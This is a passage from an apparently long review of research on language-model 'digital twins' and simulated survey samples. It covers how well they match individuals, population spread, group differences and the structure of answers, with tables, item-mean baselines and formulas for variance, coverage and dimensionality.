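The full record improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, a difference that could easily be chance. It raised the correlation more, and Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from the full record answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. The model without any information also has a correlation above zero, because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.

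The average correlation of 0.197 is weak, but for one outcome, a measure of feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full record. Changing the model or the temperature did not help much. The best version Peng and colleagues tried, GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, reached 0.232. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

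Peng and colleagues also identified five patterns in the errors, which they call distortions. "Insufficient individuation" means that twins stay too close to the model's default. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On scales converted to run from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 from the answer the model gave without a persona, but 0.252 from the real person's. "Stereotyping" means that twins stay too close to the demographic twin, whose answer was on average only 0.132 away. These comparisons somewhat overstate both problems, because a human answer contains noise that even a perfect twin could not predict.

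The twins showed three other distortions. They were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views ("representation bias"). Their answers were more favorable toward other people and toward technology, such as algorithmic hiring, than their humans' answers were ("ideological biases"). On questions with a correct answer, they tended to be right when people were not ("hyper-rationality"). A default option did not sway the twins in a new experiment but strongly swayed them in a famous one, presumably because the model's training data described that experiment.

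### Why the average answer scores so well

The two projects seem to disagree, since twins from the same dataset did well in one test and badly in the other. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) attributes this to how the twins were scored. Predictions that are merely close to the item mean, the average human answer to the question, can get a high accuracy score but not a high correlation across people.

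Suppose three people answer four questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and a program predicts the average answer for everyone.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 0.94 |
| Person B | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Person C | 70 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 0.98 |
| **Prediction for everyone** | 80 | 70 | 40 | 20 | |

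The predictions are off by 6.7 points on average, so the accuracy is 93 percent, and they correlate almost perfectly with each person's answers, even though the program does not distinguish between the three people. A twin that always answers exactly 10 points lower than the real person would rank the three people correctly on every question, but its accuracy would be only 90 percent.

Ahn and colleagues tried the program in this example on four public datasets. They used other participants' average answer to a question as the prediction for each person, then compared these predictions with ones that earlier studies had released or that those studies' models produced. The datasets were the 19 studies, Twin-2K-500, Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 answers to four ANES questions, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. The model for SocSci210 was a version of Qwen2.5-14B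 that its developers had trained on 170 of the experiments, and Ahn and colleagues tested it on the other 40.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean | Variance in deviations that the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 studies (GPT-4.1) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 (GPT-4.1-mini) | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES (GPT-3) | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 (trained Qwen2.5) | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

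The item mean was more accurate than the simulated people in every comparison, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The datasets define accuracy differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable. On Twin-2K-500, the twins' accuracy is 89 percent of the participants' own consistency, compared with 93 percent for predicting the same answer for everybody.

Ahn and colleagues use the item mean to check what the score shows, not as a recommended way to predict people. If a prediction with no information about individuals can get 93 percent, then 89 percent is no evidence of knowledge about individuals. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* left out baselines of this kind because they are calculated from human answers to the very question being predicted, which the language model doesn't have. That would be a good objection to recommending the item mean for prediction,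 but it doesn't rule out using it as a check. Most of the literature has skipped this check. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use language models in place of people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how well the item mean would have done.

### What is left after the average

To measure individual knowledge alone, Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean from both the person's answer and the model's prediction. With z for the answer of person p to item i, ẑ for the prediction and z̄ for the item mean:

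d_pi = z_pi − z̄_i

d̂_pi = ẑ_pi − z̄_i

R² = Corr(d, d̂)²

In the example, person A's deviations are 10, −10, 10 and 0. The program gets no credit because its deviations are all zero. The twin that was always 10 points too low has an R² of 1.

This R² ranges from 1.8 to 10.8 percent across the real datasets (last column of the table above). The 4.4 percent for the 19 studies corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, about what Peng and colleagues found. A small part of the shortfall comes from the model's errors about the averages, which still lower R² when they differ between questions. Subtracting the model's own average from its predictions raises the 4.4 percent to 5.7 percent.

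The twins do contain some information about the people they were built from. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned each participant's predictions to another participant in the same study, repeating this 10,000 times, and R² never rose above 0.036 percent.

A low R² could also mean that people's deviations are mostly noise, which nobody could predict. Twin-2K-500 can be used to check this because its participants answered some questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used generalizability theory to divide the variance in deviations for 49 of these questions.

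| Part of the deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Person signal: a stable tendency to answer high or low on all questions | 6.4% |
| Person-by-item signal: a stable view on the particular question | 54.8% |
| Noise: whatever changed between the two occasions | 38.8% |

Of the variance, 61.2 percent is stable, which is the most any predictor could explain. The twins explained 5.3 percent, about an eleventh of that maximum. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, which would inflate the stable share, but memory would have to account for nearly all of that share for the twins' result to be close to the maximum.

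Nearly nine tenths of the stable part is person-by-item signal. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal.

A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovers 58 percent of the person-by-item signal. It doesn't recover all of it because the earlier answer is also noisy. If an answer contains 54.8 parts of signal and about 37.5 parts of noise specific to that question and occasion, we would expect it to recover 54.8 / 92.3, or 59 percent. The twins never saw these earlier answers, so this isn't a fair comparison either, but it does show that the signal exists and can be detected.

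Participants in the 19 studies answered each question only once. If the stable share in these studies is also 61.2 percent, the full record recovers 9 percent of the person-by-item signal, about the same as in Twin-2K-500.

### More facts, other models, more training

Twins predicted better when given more information about the person. In the 19 studies, R² rose from 0.1 percent with no information to 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full record. Much of the second increase came from the person signal, of which the demographic twins had recovered nothing. For the person-by-item signal, 14 demographic facts recovered 3.1 points of the variance in deviations, nearly three quarters of the 4.3 points recovered with the full record of more than 500 answers.

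Other models did no better with the full record. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 2.2 and 3.4 percent. Neither asking the model to reason step by step nor raising the temperature helped. In Twin-2K-500, R² stayed between 3.9 and 6.2 percent across changes in prompt, answer format, temperature and model.

Fine-tuning, or further training on human answers, made one model's answers vary more but match the right people less well. Peng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' answers in Twin-2K-500. When Ahn and colleagues scored it on the 19 new studies, the spread of its answers had risen from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal had fallen from 4.3 points to 1.7. Its averages were also off by 20 points out of 100, up from 9.

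A GPT-4.1-mini that the Twin-2K-500 team fine-tuned on 500 of the dataset's personas lost even more signal, falling from 5.7 points to 0.5. This evidence covers only two models, and little is known about how the second was trained. Peng and colleagues also report that their model had become worse at following instructions, which could explain some of the loss.

On SocSci210, fine-tuning one version of the Qwen model on people's answers in some experiments did not help it predict answers in others. Its R² was 7.6 percent on the 170 experiments it had trained on and 0.7 percent on the 40 it had not. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, scored 1.5 percent on the first set and 1.8 percent on the second.

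### Missing information or unused information?

A twin might miss the person-by-item signal because the record has no information about it, or because the model doesn't use the information that is there. These two problems would need different remedies.

Ahn and colleagues also tested a simpler method on the same records: ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. For each question, they fitted the regression to some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict the deviations of participants not included in the fitting. Its R² was 9.0 percent in the 19 studies and 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4 and 5.3 percent for the language models.

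The records therefore contain two or three times as much usable information as the models extracted. But the regression was trained on hundreds of answers to the target question, while the models had no such answers to show which parts of a record matter. Ahn and colleagues don't treat the regression and the models as competitors. Even with those training answers, the regression explained only a quarter of the stable variance in Twin-2K-500. A more flexible method might extract more, but a good part of the signal is probably not in the records.

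The twins' success also depends heavily on the question. On ten items that asked participants whether they supported various policies, the model recovered 13.4 of 55.7 points of person-by-item signal, or about a quarter. On 29 items less connected to politics, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points. The records include party and ideology, which are clearly relevant to policy views. Twins don't necessarily do well on politics in general, though, since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations than usual for the political outcomes in their 19 studies.

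Park and colleagues' revised paper offers the best evidence that a twin can do well when its record is closely related to the question. It adds twins given a participant's other survey answers, including the rest of the GSS, and twins given both those answers and the interview. It removes 27 GSS questions that were too similar to interview questions. It also compares the twins with decision trees, a statistical method trained, like the ridge regression, on other participants' answers to the target question.

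| Prediction | Same GSS answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% |
| Decision trees with demographics | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees with demographics and other survey answers | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

These twins do more than predict the average answer, so they are not what Ahn and colleagues call item-mean surrogates. The best ones beat the demographic trees by more than 10 points, even though the trees were trained on other people's answers to each question. Without any such training, they also matched the trees that had a person's other survey answers. For individual questions, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the participants' answers reached 0.64 when the options were ordered and 0.76 when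 they were yes or no, compared with 0.76 and 0.88 when the participants were retested. These figures estimate the correlation between the attitudes behind the answers, which makes them higher than ordinary correlations, but that alone can't explain why they are so far above 0.2.

The revision also responds to Peng and colleagues by repeating their tests for the five distortions. Twins given only demographics again resembled the model's default more than the real person, matching the default on 75 percent of answers and the person on 61 percent. Twins given interview and survey answers matched the default on 64 percent and the person on 73 percent. Oded Netzer, who worked on the 19 studies, and Rajan Sambandam wrote a 2026 paper on scoring. According to Ahn and colleagues, that paper also separates differences between questions from differences between people.

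Park and colleagues' higher scores probably owe more to the questions asked than to a better model. Going from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the normalized accuracy of the interview twins only from 0.85 to about 0.87, on slightly different sets of questions. Many GSS items concern work, religion and family, which people talk about when they tell their life story. The interviews state the answer to about one item in ten and give grounds for inferring it for roughly another four in ten. For example, a student who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. For the attitude questions, the survey twins can draw on dozens of the person's other attitudes. Neither record contains anything as closely related to the economic games, where the same twins' choices correlate with those of the real people at only about 0.11. Their average error in the games was about the same as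 if they had predicted the average choice for everybody.

Several authors, including Park, founded or hold equity in companies that sell simulations of people, although they collected the data before those companies existed. They also reported the unflattering result for the games.

Fine-tuning also worked better here than in the 19 studies. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on participants' interviews and answers, then tested it on people who were not in the training data. It matched 75.2 percent of their GSS answers, compared with 69.0 percent before training. The same training with only demographics reached 62.2 percent, so most of the benefit depended on having a detailed record of the person. But unlike the model in the 19 studies, this one was trained on other people's answers to the same questions it was tested on. A researcher with a new question would have to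 survey several hundred people to get such answers.

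## Does the simulated population have the spread and structure of a human one?

Digital twins recover little of what distinguishes one person from another, but their errors may cancel out and leave accurate averages for the population as a whole. To match a human population, a simulation must also reproduce how much people disagree, how much groups differ, and which opinions tend to go together. It can get any one of these right and the others wrong.

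### Averages and rankings

Simulated respondents have done best at predicting the results of experiments. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, totaling 119,330 participants and 469 effects. Typically in such experiments, a random half of the participants read a message, the other half don't, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans in each condition, then calculated the differences between the simulated averages.

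An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 70 experiments with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. It reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. Human forecasters did no better. Many of the experiments were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have been trained on their published results.

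This is an impressive result, but predicting an effect is easier than reproducing a population. Suppose people rate a policy at 3.0 without the message and 3.4 with it, while simulated people rate it at 3.8 and 4.2. Both simulated ratings are 0.8 too high, but the predicted effect of 0.4 is exactly right. Correlation also doesn't change when every prediction is too large by the same factor. If three real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the predictions are 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is still 1. The simulated people don't have to differ from one another either, since one typical American who answered once in each condition could give the right difference.

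Companies use average ratings to choose between products. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier et al., 2025), by a team from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, compared simulated consumers with 9,300 human answers from 57 surveys on personal care products. The models gave free-text answers about how likely they were to buy a product, and the team converted each answer to a five-point rating by comparing it with reference statements. The simulated average ratings of the products reached 90 percent of human test-retest reliability. If the averages from two human samples correlated at 0.90 across products, for example, the simulated averages would correlate with the human ones at about 0.81. That is good enough to discard weak ideas early, but it is little evidence of which customers would buy a product.

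Elections are a harder test, because simulated polls have to get the level right as well as the order. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated polls with the results of 14 races. The typical (root-mean-square) error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for simulated polls and 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races is a small sample. Still, the simulations showed no clear advantage over existing polls.

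A simulated average can also be stable without being accurate. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves and compared 21 datasets generated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini with three human samples. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a summary on the blog of the research center CRC TRR 190, reports that the simulated samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing human ones.

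### Why predictions are narrower than people

Simulated answers often vary too little. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, call this variance collapse and trace the finding to an early comparison between ChatGPT personas and the ANES respondents they were based on. That comparison used feeling thermometers, on which people rate their feelings toward various groups. Ku and colleagues found that the problem is not limited to language models.

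The variance of any answer Y splits into two parts, given some information X about each person:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

E[Y | X] is the average answer among people with the same X, so the first term is the variance between kinds of people and the second is the variance among people of the same kind. A method that predicts the average for each kind reproduces the first term and omits the second. If X explains a share R² of the human variance, the predictions have R² times that variance and √R² times the human standard deviation. The 31 persona attributes explained 19 percent of the variance in Europe. With that share, even perfect predictions of the average would have only 44 percent of the human standard deviation. A better model could not fix this, because X doesn't contain the information that explains the remaining variance.

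Ku and colleagues compared language models with ordinary statistical methods on a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Three open models predicted each respondent's answers to 14 questions from five demographic facts, 28 of the respondent's other answers and the overall distributions of answers. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was trained on other respondents and used the respondent's facts and answers. A logistic regression used only the demographic facts.

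| Method | Exact answers | Standard deviation relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | none (no spread) |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

The last column is a ratio of standard deviations, although Ku and colleagues call it a variance ratio. The losses are larger when measured as variance. A ratio of 0.72 leaves about half of the human variance, and 0.38 leaves about a seventh.

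The random forest was the most accurate method but had a narrower spread than two of the language models. On whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good for the country, its standard deviation was only 0.20 times the human one, against 0.32 to 0.46 for the language models. So a narrow spread doesn't prove that a model predicts people badly. It may result from predicting them well, because a method that stays close to the expected answer avoids large errors.

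A wide spread doesn't prove understanding either. One question asked respondents to place themselves between independence from China (0) and unification (10). The answers of gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 varied more than people's, with ratios of 1.24 and 1.12, yet the three language models gave the exact answer only 23 percent of the time on average, compared with 56 percent for the random forest. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on this sensitive subject. But if hedging meant staying near the middle, the models' answers should have varied less than people's, and in two of the three models they varied more.

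A newer and larger commercial model also loses variance. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. The researchers generated 30 simulated respondents for every real one and asked them eight questions about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether certain behavior is ever justifiable. The averages were moderately accurate, but the simulated opinions again varied less than the human ones.

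Lam and colleagues ran their simulations twice, once with repeated calls that each covered part of the questionnaire and once with the whole questionnaire in a single call. Of 75 preprints they reviewed, 66 used repeated calls and 17 used a single call, with eight using both. In Singapore, the single call cost half as much, took about a seventh of the time and matched the human data at least as well. But it had the same weaknesses, including the narrow spread.

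### Differences between groups

A researcher could restore the total variance and still misrepresent the groups within the population. Suppose two equally large groups answer a yes-or-no question, and a model gives every member their group's most common answer.

| | Real "yes" share, group A | Real "yes" share, group B | Simulated share, group A | Simulated share, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 60% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
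| Question 2 | 80% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The real gap between the groups is 20 points on both questions. In the simulation, it grows to 100 points on question 1 and vanishes on question 2, where everyone gives the same answer. The total variance on question 1 is still correct, because half of all people say yes in both the real and simulated populations, so checking only the overall spread would miss the error. Real models are rarely this extreme, but many lean toward the most common answer, which can both exaggerate divisions and create false agreement.

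The Pew Research Center compared digital twins with its own polling. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) concluded that the simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

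Simulated answers can also be accurate overall but wrong about subgroups. In an early test that Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarizes, simulated answers to common political questions came within four percentage points of human answers overall. Within subgroups, the error averaged 10 points and reached 30 in the smallest. Part of the subgroup error is noise in the human data. A subgroup of only 50 people has a margin of error of up to 14 points in either direction, which is unlikely to account for an error of 30.

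Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, applied a stricter standard by testing three leading models against a baseline that gives every group the survey's average answer. Like the item mean in tests of individuals, this baseline serves only to check what the personas add. The models answered for groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment, and Ratto compared the results with ten high-quality American and Canadian surveys. The models' answers were on average less accurate than the baseline, so by this check the personas' information about groups reduced accuracy.

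The errors had no consistent direction that a researcher could correct for. Depending on the topic, the models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely showed correctly which groups differ most. On some questions about access to services and other lived experience, real differences disappeared. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group on the same question in different ways. Agreement between two models would therefore be some reassurance, but switching models wouldn't fix the problem.

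### Answers that go together

A simulation could have the right averages, spread and group differences and still consist of people whose combinations of answers don't occur in the real population. Suppose half of a population answers "yes" to two questions and the other half answers "no" to both. A simulation in which half the people answer "yes, no" and the other half "no, yes" would match the 50-50 split on each question, but none of its people would answer the pair of questions as a real person does.

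The links between answers split in the same way as the variance:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Cov(E[Y₁ | X], E[Y₂ | X]) + E[Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | X)]

Here X is the persona text. The first term is the link between two answers that comes from the described facts, as when conservatives tend to give one answer to both questions and liberals another. The second is the link that remains among people who share a description. If the model answers each question in a separate call, the second term is zero, because nothing connects the two answers once the persona is fixed. The first term can still be too large. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the answers were so closely linked that they had about five effective dimensions instead of nearly ten. A simulated population's answers can therefore be too strongly linked across personas even when they aren't linked at all among people with the same persona.

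Lam and colleagues examined these links with multiple correspondence analysis, which maps all the answer options and places two close together if the same respondents tend to choose both. They then used Procrustes analysis, which aligns the simulated map with the human one as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. The maps had little in common, although the simulated averages were moderately accurate. Putting the whole questionnaire in one call, which lets later answers depend on earlier ones, did not solve the problem.

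### Coverage, uniformity and complexity

A questionnaire with 44 items places each person at a point in a 44-dimensional space, with one dimension for each answer. A population forms a cloud of points, so the shape of a simulated population can be compared with that of a human one. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for the BFI-44, a standard test of five broad personality traits. They built 1,144 personas from combinations of 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight models take the test as each persona. The human data came from 2,058 participants in Twin-2K-500. Xiao and colleagues use the term "persona collapse" when different personas give much the same answers, and they measure the shape of the cloud in three ways.

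*Coverage* is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person no farther away than their k-th nearest human neighbor. The human sample always scores 1, because every real person has other humans within that distance.

*Uniformity* is how evenly the simulated people are spread over the region they occupy. The Hopkins statistic compares two sets of distances:

H = Σ u / (Σ u + Σ w)

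Each u is the distance from a randomly placed point to the nearest simulated person, and each w is the distance from a simulated person to the nearest other one. If people are scattered at random, the two distances are similar and H is about 0.5. If people form tight clusters, most random points are far from anyone while each person has a close neighbor, and H approaches 1. If people are evenly spaced, as on a grid, H moves toward 0.

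*Complexity* is the number of directions in which people vary around a given point. Coverage can miss this. In one of Xiao and colleagues' illustrations, a single curved line passes through 89 percent of the human spheres, though people on a line differ in only one way. They estimate the local dimension at a person x from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbors:

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1 / (k − 1)) Σ log(r_ℓ / r_k) ]

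The sum runs over the nearest k − 1 neighbors. The formula works because the number of neighbors grows faster with distance in more dimensions. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbors on a line, quadruples it on a plane and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. In ten dimensions, most neighbors therefore lie near the outer edge, at almost the same distance from the point. With two neighbors, the estimated dimension is 1.4 if the nearer one is half as far away as the other, and 9.5 if it is 90 percent as far away.

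| | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity (LID) | Fidelity | Gap between high and low personas (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
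| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight simulated populations are more clustered than real people and have at most about half the human complexity. Qwen3-4B reaches 80 percent of the human spheres, but its simulated people vary in only half as many directions as real people. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, used only the answers 1, 3 and 5, and 84 percent of its answers were 3.

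MiniMax-M2-Her looks like the exception because its population is evenly scattered and more complex than the human one, but that population lies almost entirely outside the human region. Random answers would also be highly complex, because noise varies in every direction at once. Another task suggests that noise explains part of the model's complexity. Xiao and colleagues had each persona introduce itself three times and measured features of the wording. For MiniMax-M2-Her, the intraclass correlation was only 0.17, so 83 percent of the variation came from differences between introductions by the same persona. The other models had higher correlations, but none exceeded 0.51.

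The human figure of 14.4 probably includes noise too, so the right target for a consistent model is somewhat lower. But the gap between 14.4 and 5 seems too wide for noise alone to explain.

How much a simulated population collapses also depends on the task. On 131 moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B gave the widest range of answers of any model, while Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage on personality, gave the same answer for every persona on 17 dilemmas. Political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variance in any model's moral judgments. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the dilemmas, so they could not say how much it should explain. In other studies, political facts influenced simulated answers far too much, so persona prompts do not consistently overstate or understate the influence of politics.

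### More personas and more faithful personas

To test whether a larger sample would fill the gaps, Xiao and colleagues drew between 50 and 1,100 of their personas and measured the cloud at each size. Human samples quickly reached their final coverage. The models' populations gained little coverage or complexity from extra personas and became more clustered, because new personas mostly landed close to earlier ones.

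Some of this clustering may come from the personas. Each has a low, neutral or high level on each of the five traits, which allows 243 (3⁵) combinations. A model that responded only to these levels would sort any number of personas into at most 243 groups, whereas real people fall anywhere along each trait. More varied trait descriptions might therefore help, although adding more similar ones did not.

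The last two columns of the table show how well the models follow the persona. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the level a persona should have and its score on the test. If the three levels are equally common, this correlation can't go much above 0.94, even when every "high" persona outscores every "neutral" one and every "neutral" one outscores every "low" one, because the personas within a level have no assigned order. So Qwen3-32B's 0.94 is close to perfect separation.

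Models that separate high and low personas this clearly also exaggerate the difference between them. The gap d is the difference between the average high and the average low persona, divided by the standard deviation within each level. It was larger than 6 in all five models with a fidelity above 0.9. Xiao and colleagues note that in personality research, a gap of 2 between groups already counts as huge.

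That comparison is rather strict, since researchers don't usually form human groups by sorting people on the trait itself. If people's scores were normally distributed, the gap between the top third and the bottom third would be about 4.1. The two models with middling fidelity scores, Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B, have gaps of almost exactly that size. The five most faithful models have gaps of 7.7 to 13.7, which are too large even by this standard. Their high and low personas are too far apart, and the personas within each level are too similar.

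Xiao and colleagues describe a tradeoff between fidelity and diversity. Their figures support a tradeoff between fidelity and realistic differences, but not between fidelity and coverage. The five most faithful models cover 38 to 64 percent of the human region, while the other three cover 6, 16 and 80 percent. Ignoring the persona didn't bring MiniMax-M2-Her any closer to the human population.

Seven of the models have at most 32 billion parameters, and none is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But within the Qwen3 family, the largest model exaggerated traits the most and had the lowest complexity, so size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem.

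### Does every real person have a simulated counterpart?

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, test whole respondents with a single number, which they call the respondent coverage gap. For each real person, they find the simulated person with the most similar set of answers and record the distance, which is the average difference per question. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the result reflects the people whom the simulation matches worst but not a few extreme outliers. Finally, they divide by the same quantity among real people:

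gap = d₉₅(person → nearest simulated person) / d₉₅(person → nearest other person)

A value of 1 means the simulated sample is as close to the human one as a second human sample would be. Kumagae and Kaneko confirmed this by replacing the simulated respondents with other real ones, which gave 1.001 on one survey and 1.000 on the other.

They used 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 ANES. They grouped real people who share up to eight attributes, such as women aged 30 to 39, and had each model generate 100 respondents with the same description. The models answered one question at a time, with up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt.

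For comparison, Kumagae and Kaneko built simulated people without a language model. Their simplest method draws each answer independently from the human distribution for that question and group. If 30 percent of the women in a group trust the police, each simulated woman in that group has a 30 percent chance of trusting them, regardless of her other answers. A more elaborate method, the Gaussian copula, draws a set of correlated random numbers for each simulated person and converts them into answers. This preserves the human distribution for each question and how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated.

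| | WVS | WVS, distributions corrected | ANES | ANES, distributions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 1.370 | 1.232 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 1.353 | 1.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 1.347 | 1.217 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 1.332 | 1.194 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.346 | 1.202 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 1.277 | 1.198 |
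| Independent answers | 1.158 | | 1.250 | |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | | 1.091 | |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer independently, even though independent draws do not preserve any relationship between one person's answers. But the independent method had a large advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to the same people they used for the evaluation, whereas the models were given only a few attributes. Like the item mean, the independent method is useful as a check but not as a practical alternative.

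Part of the models' deficit comes from giving some answers to individual questions more or less often than people do. In the corrected columns, Kumagae and Kaneko adjust the simulated answers to match the human distribution for each question. This removes about two fifths of the models' average distance above 1. All six models then do slightly better than independent draws, so the way they link answers is at least partly human. They still reproduce human links much less well than the copula, which uses only pairs of questions.

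The remainder depends on the model. Kumagae and Kaneko also measure the reverse, the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one. A score below 1 means that simulated people are closer to real people than real people are to each other. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.72 on the WVS. Its simulated people clustered around typical sets of answers, and none resembled the respondents with unusual ones. Independent draws avoid this because they produce unusual answers at the right rate, so some artificial person is likely to share at least a few of a real person's rare opinions. GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss had the opposite problem on the ANES, with scores of 1.14 to 1.21. Many of their simulated people gave combinations of answers that were not close to any real respondent's.

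Common tests of structure can miss these failures. One score compares the correlations between questions in human and simulated data, but it depends only on how each question's answers are distributed within each group. Shuffling those answers among the group's members doesn't change the score. Independent draws therefore scored 0.994 on the WVS, almost the same as the 0.995 that one half of the human data scored against the other.

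Generating more simulated respondents reduced the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, the gap for three open models was still between 1.09 and 1.13, while independent draws had reached 1.003. If the trend continued, these models would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 respondents per group to reach 1. Changing the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed the gap by at most 0.033 in any model.

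This is a demanding test of the random-draw account, because everyone in a simulated group has the same description. Apart from varied wording and question order, only chance in the model's answers can make them differ. The results don't rule out that a silicon sample could cover a population better if every persona had its own detailed profile.

When the prompt included all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers instead of up to three, the gap shrank for every model on both surveys, and in two of the twelve cases it was clearly smaller than for independent draws. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with GPT-5.4-nano at its highest reasoning effort, also had slightly smaller gaps than independent draws on the ANES, by 0.004 to 0.016. No model matched the copula under any setting.

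## Which changes to the model or the prompt restore human variation?

Higher temperatures and larger samples did little to fill the gaps in simulated populations, so researchers have tried changing how the model is trained, who writes the personas and how many models answer. Any of these changes could widen the spread of answers, but most studies measure only the total spread. That measure can't separate realistic human variation from the other possible sources, and the increase may be only run-to-run noise or lasting differences between personas that match no real people.

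### Alignment training and two picks per person

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used a task that separates variation within a person from variation between people. Human participants saw a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", clicked on the color they most associated with it, and later did the same again. If everyone shares one vague idea of the color of obligation, two picks by one person will be as far apart as picks by two people. If people have firm ideas of their own, one person's two picks will be closer together. The score for each word is

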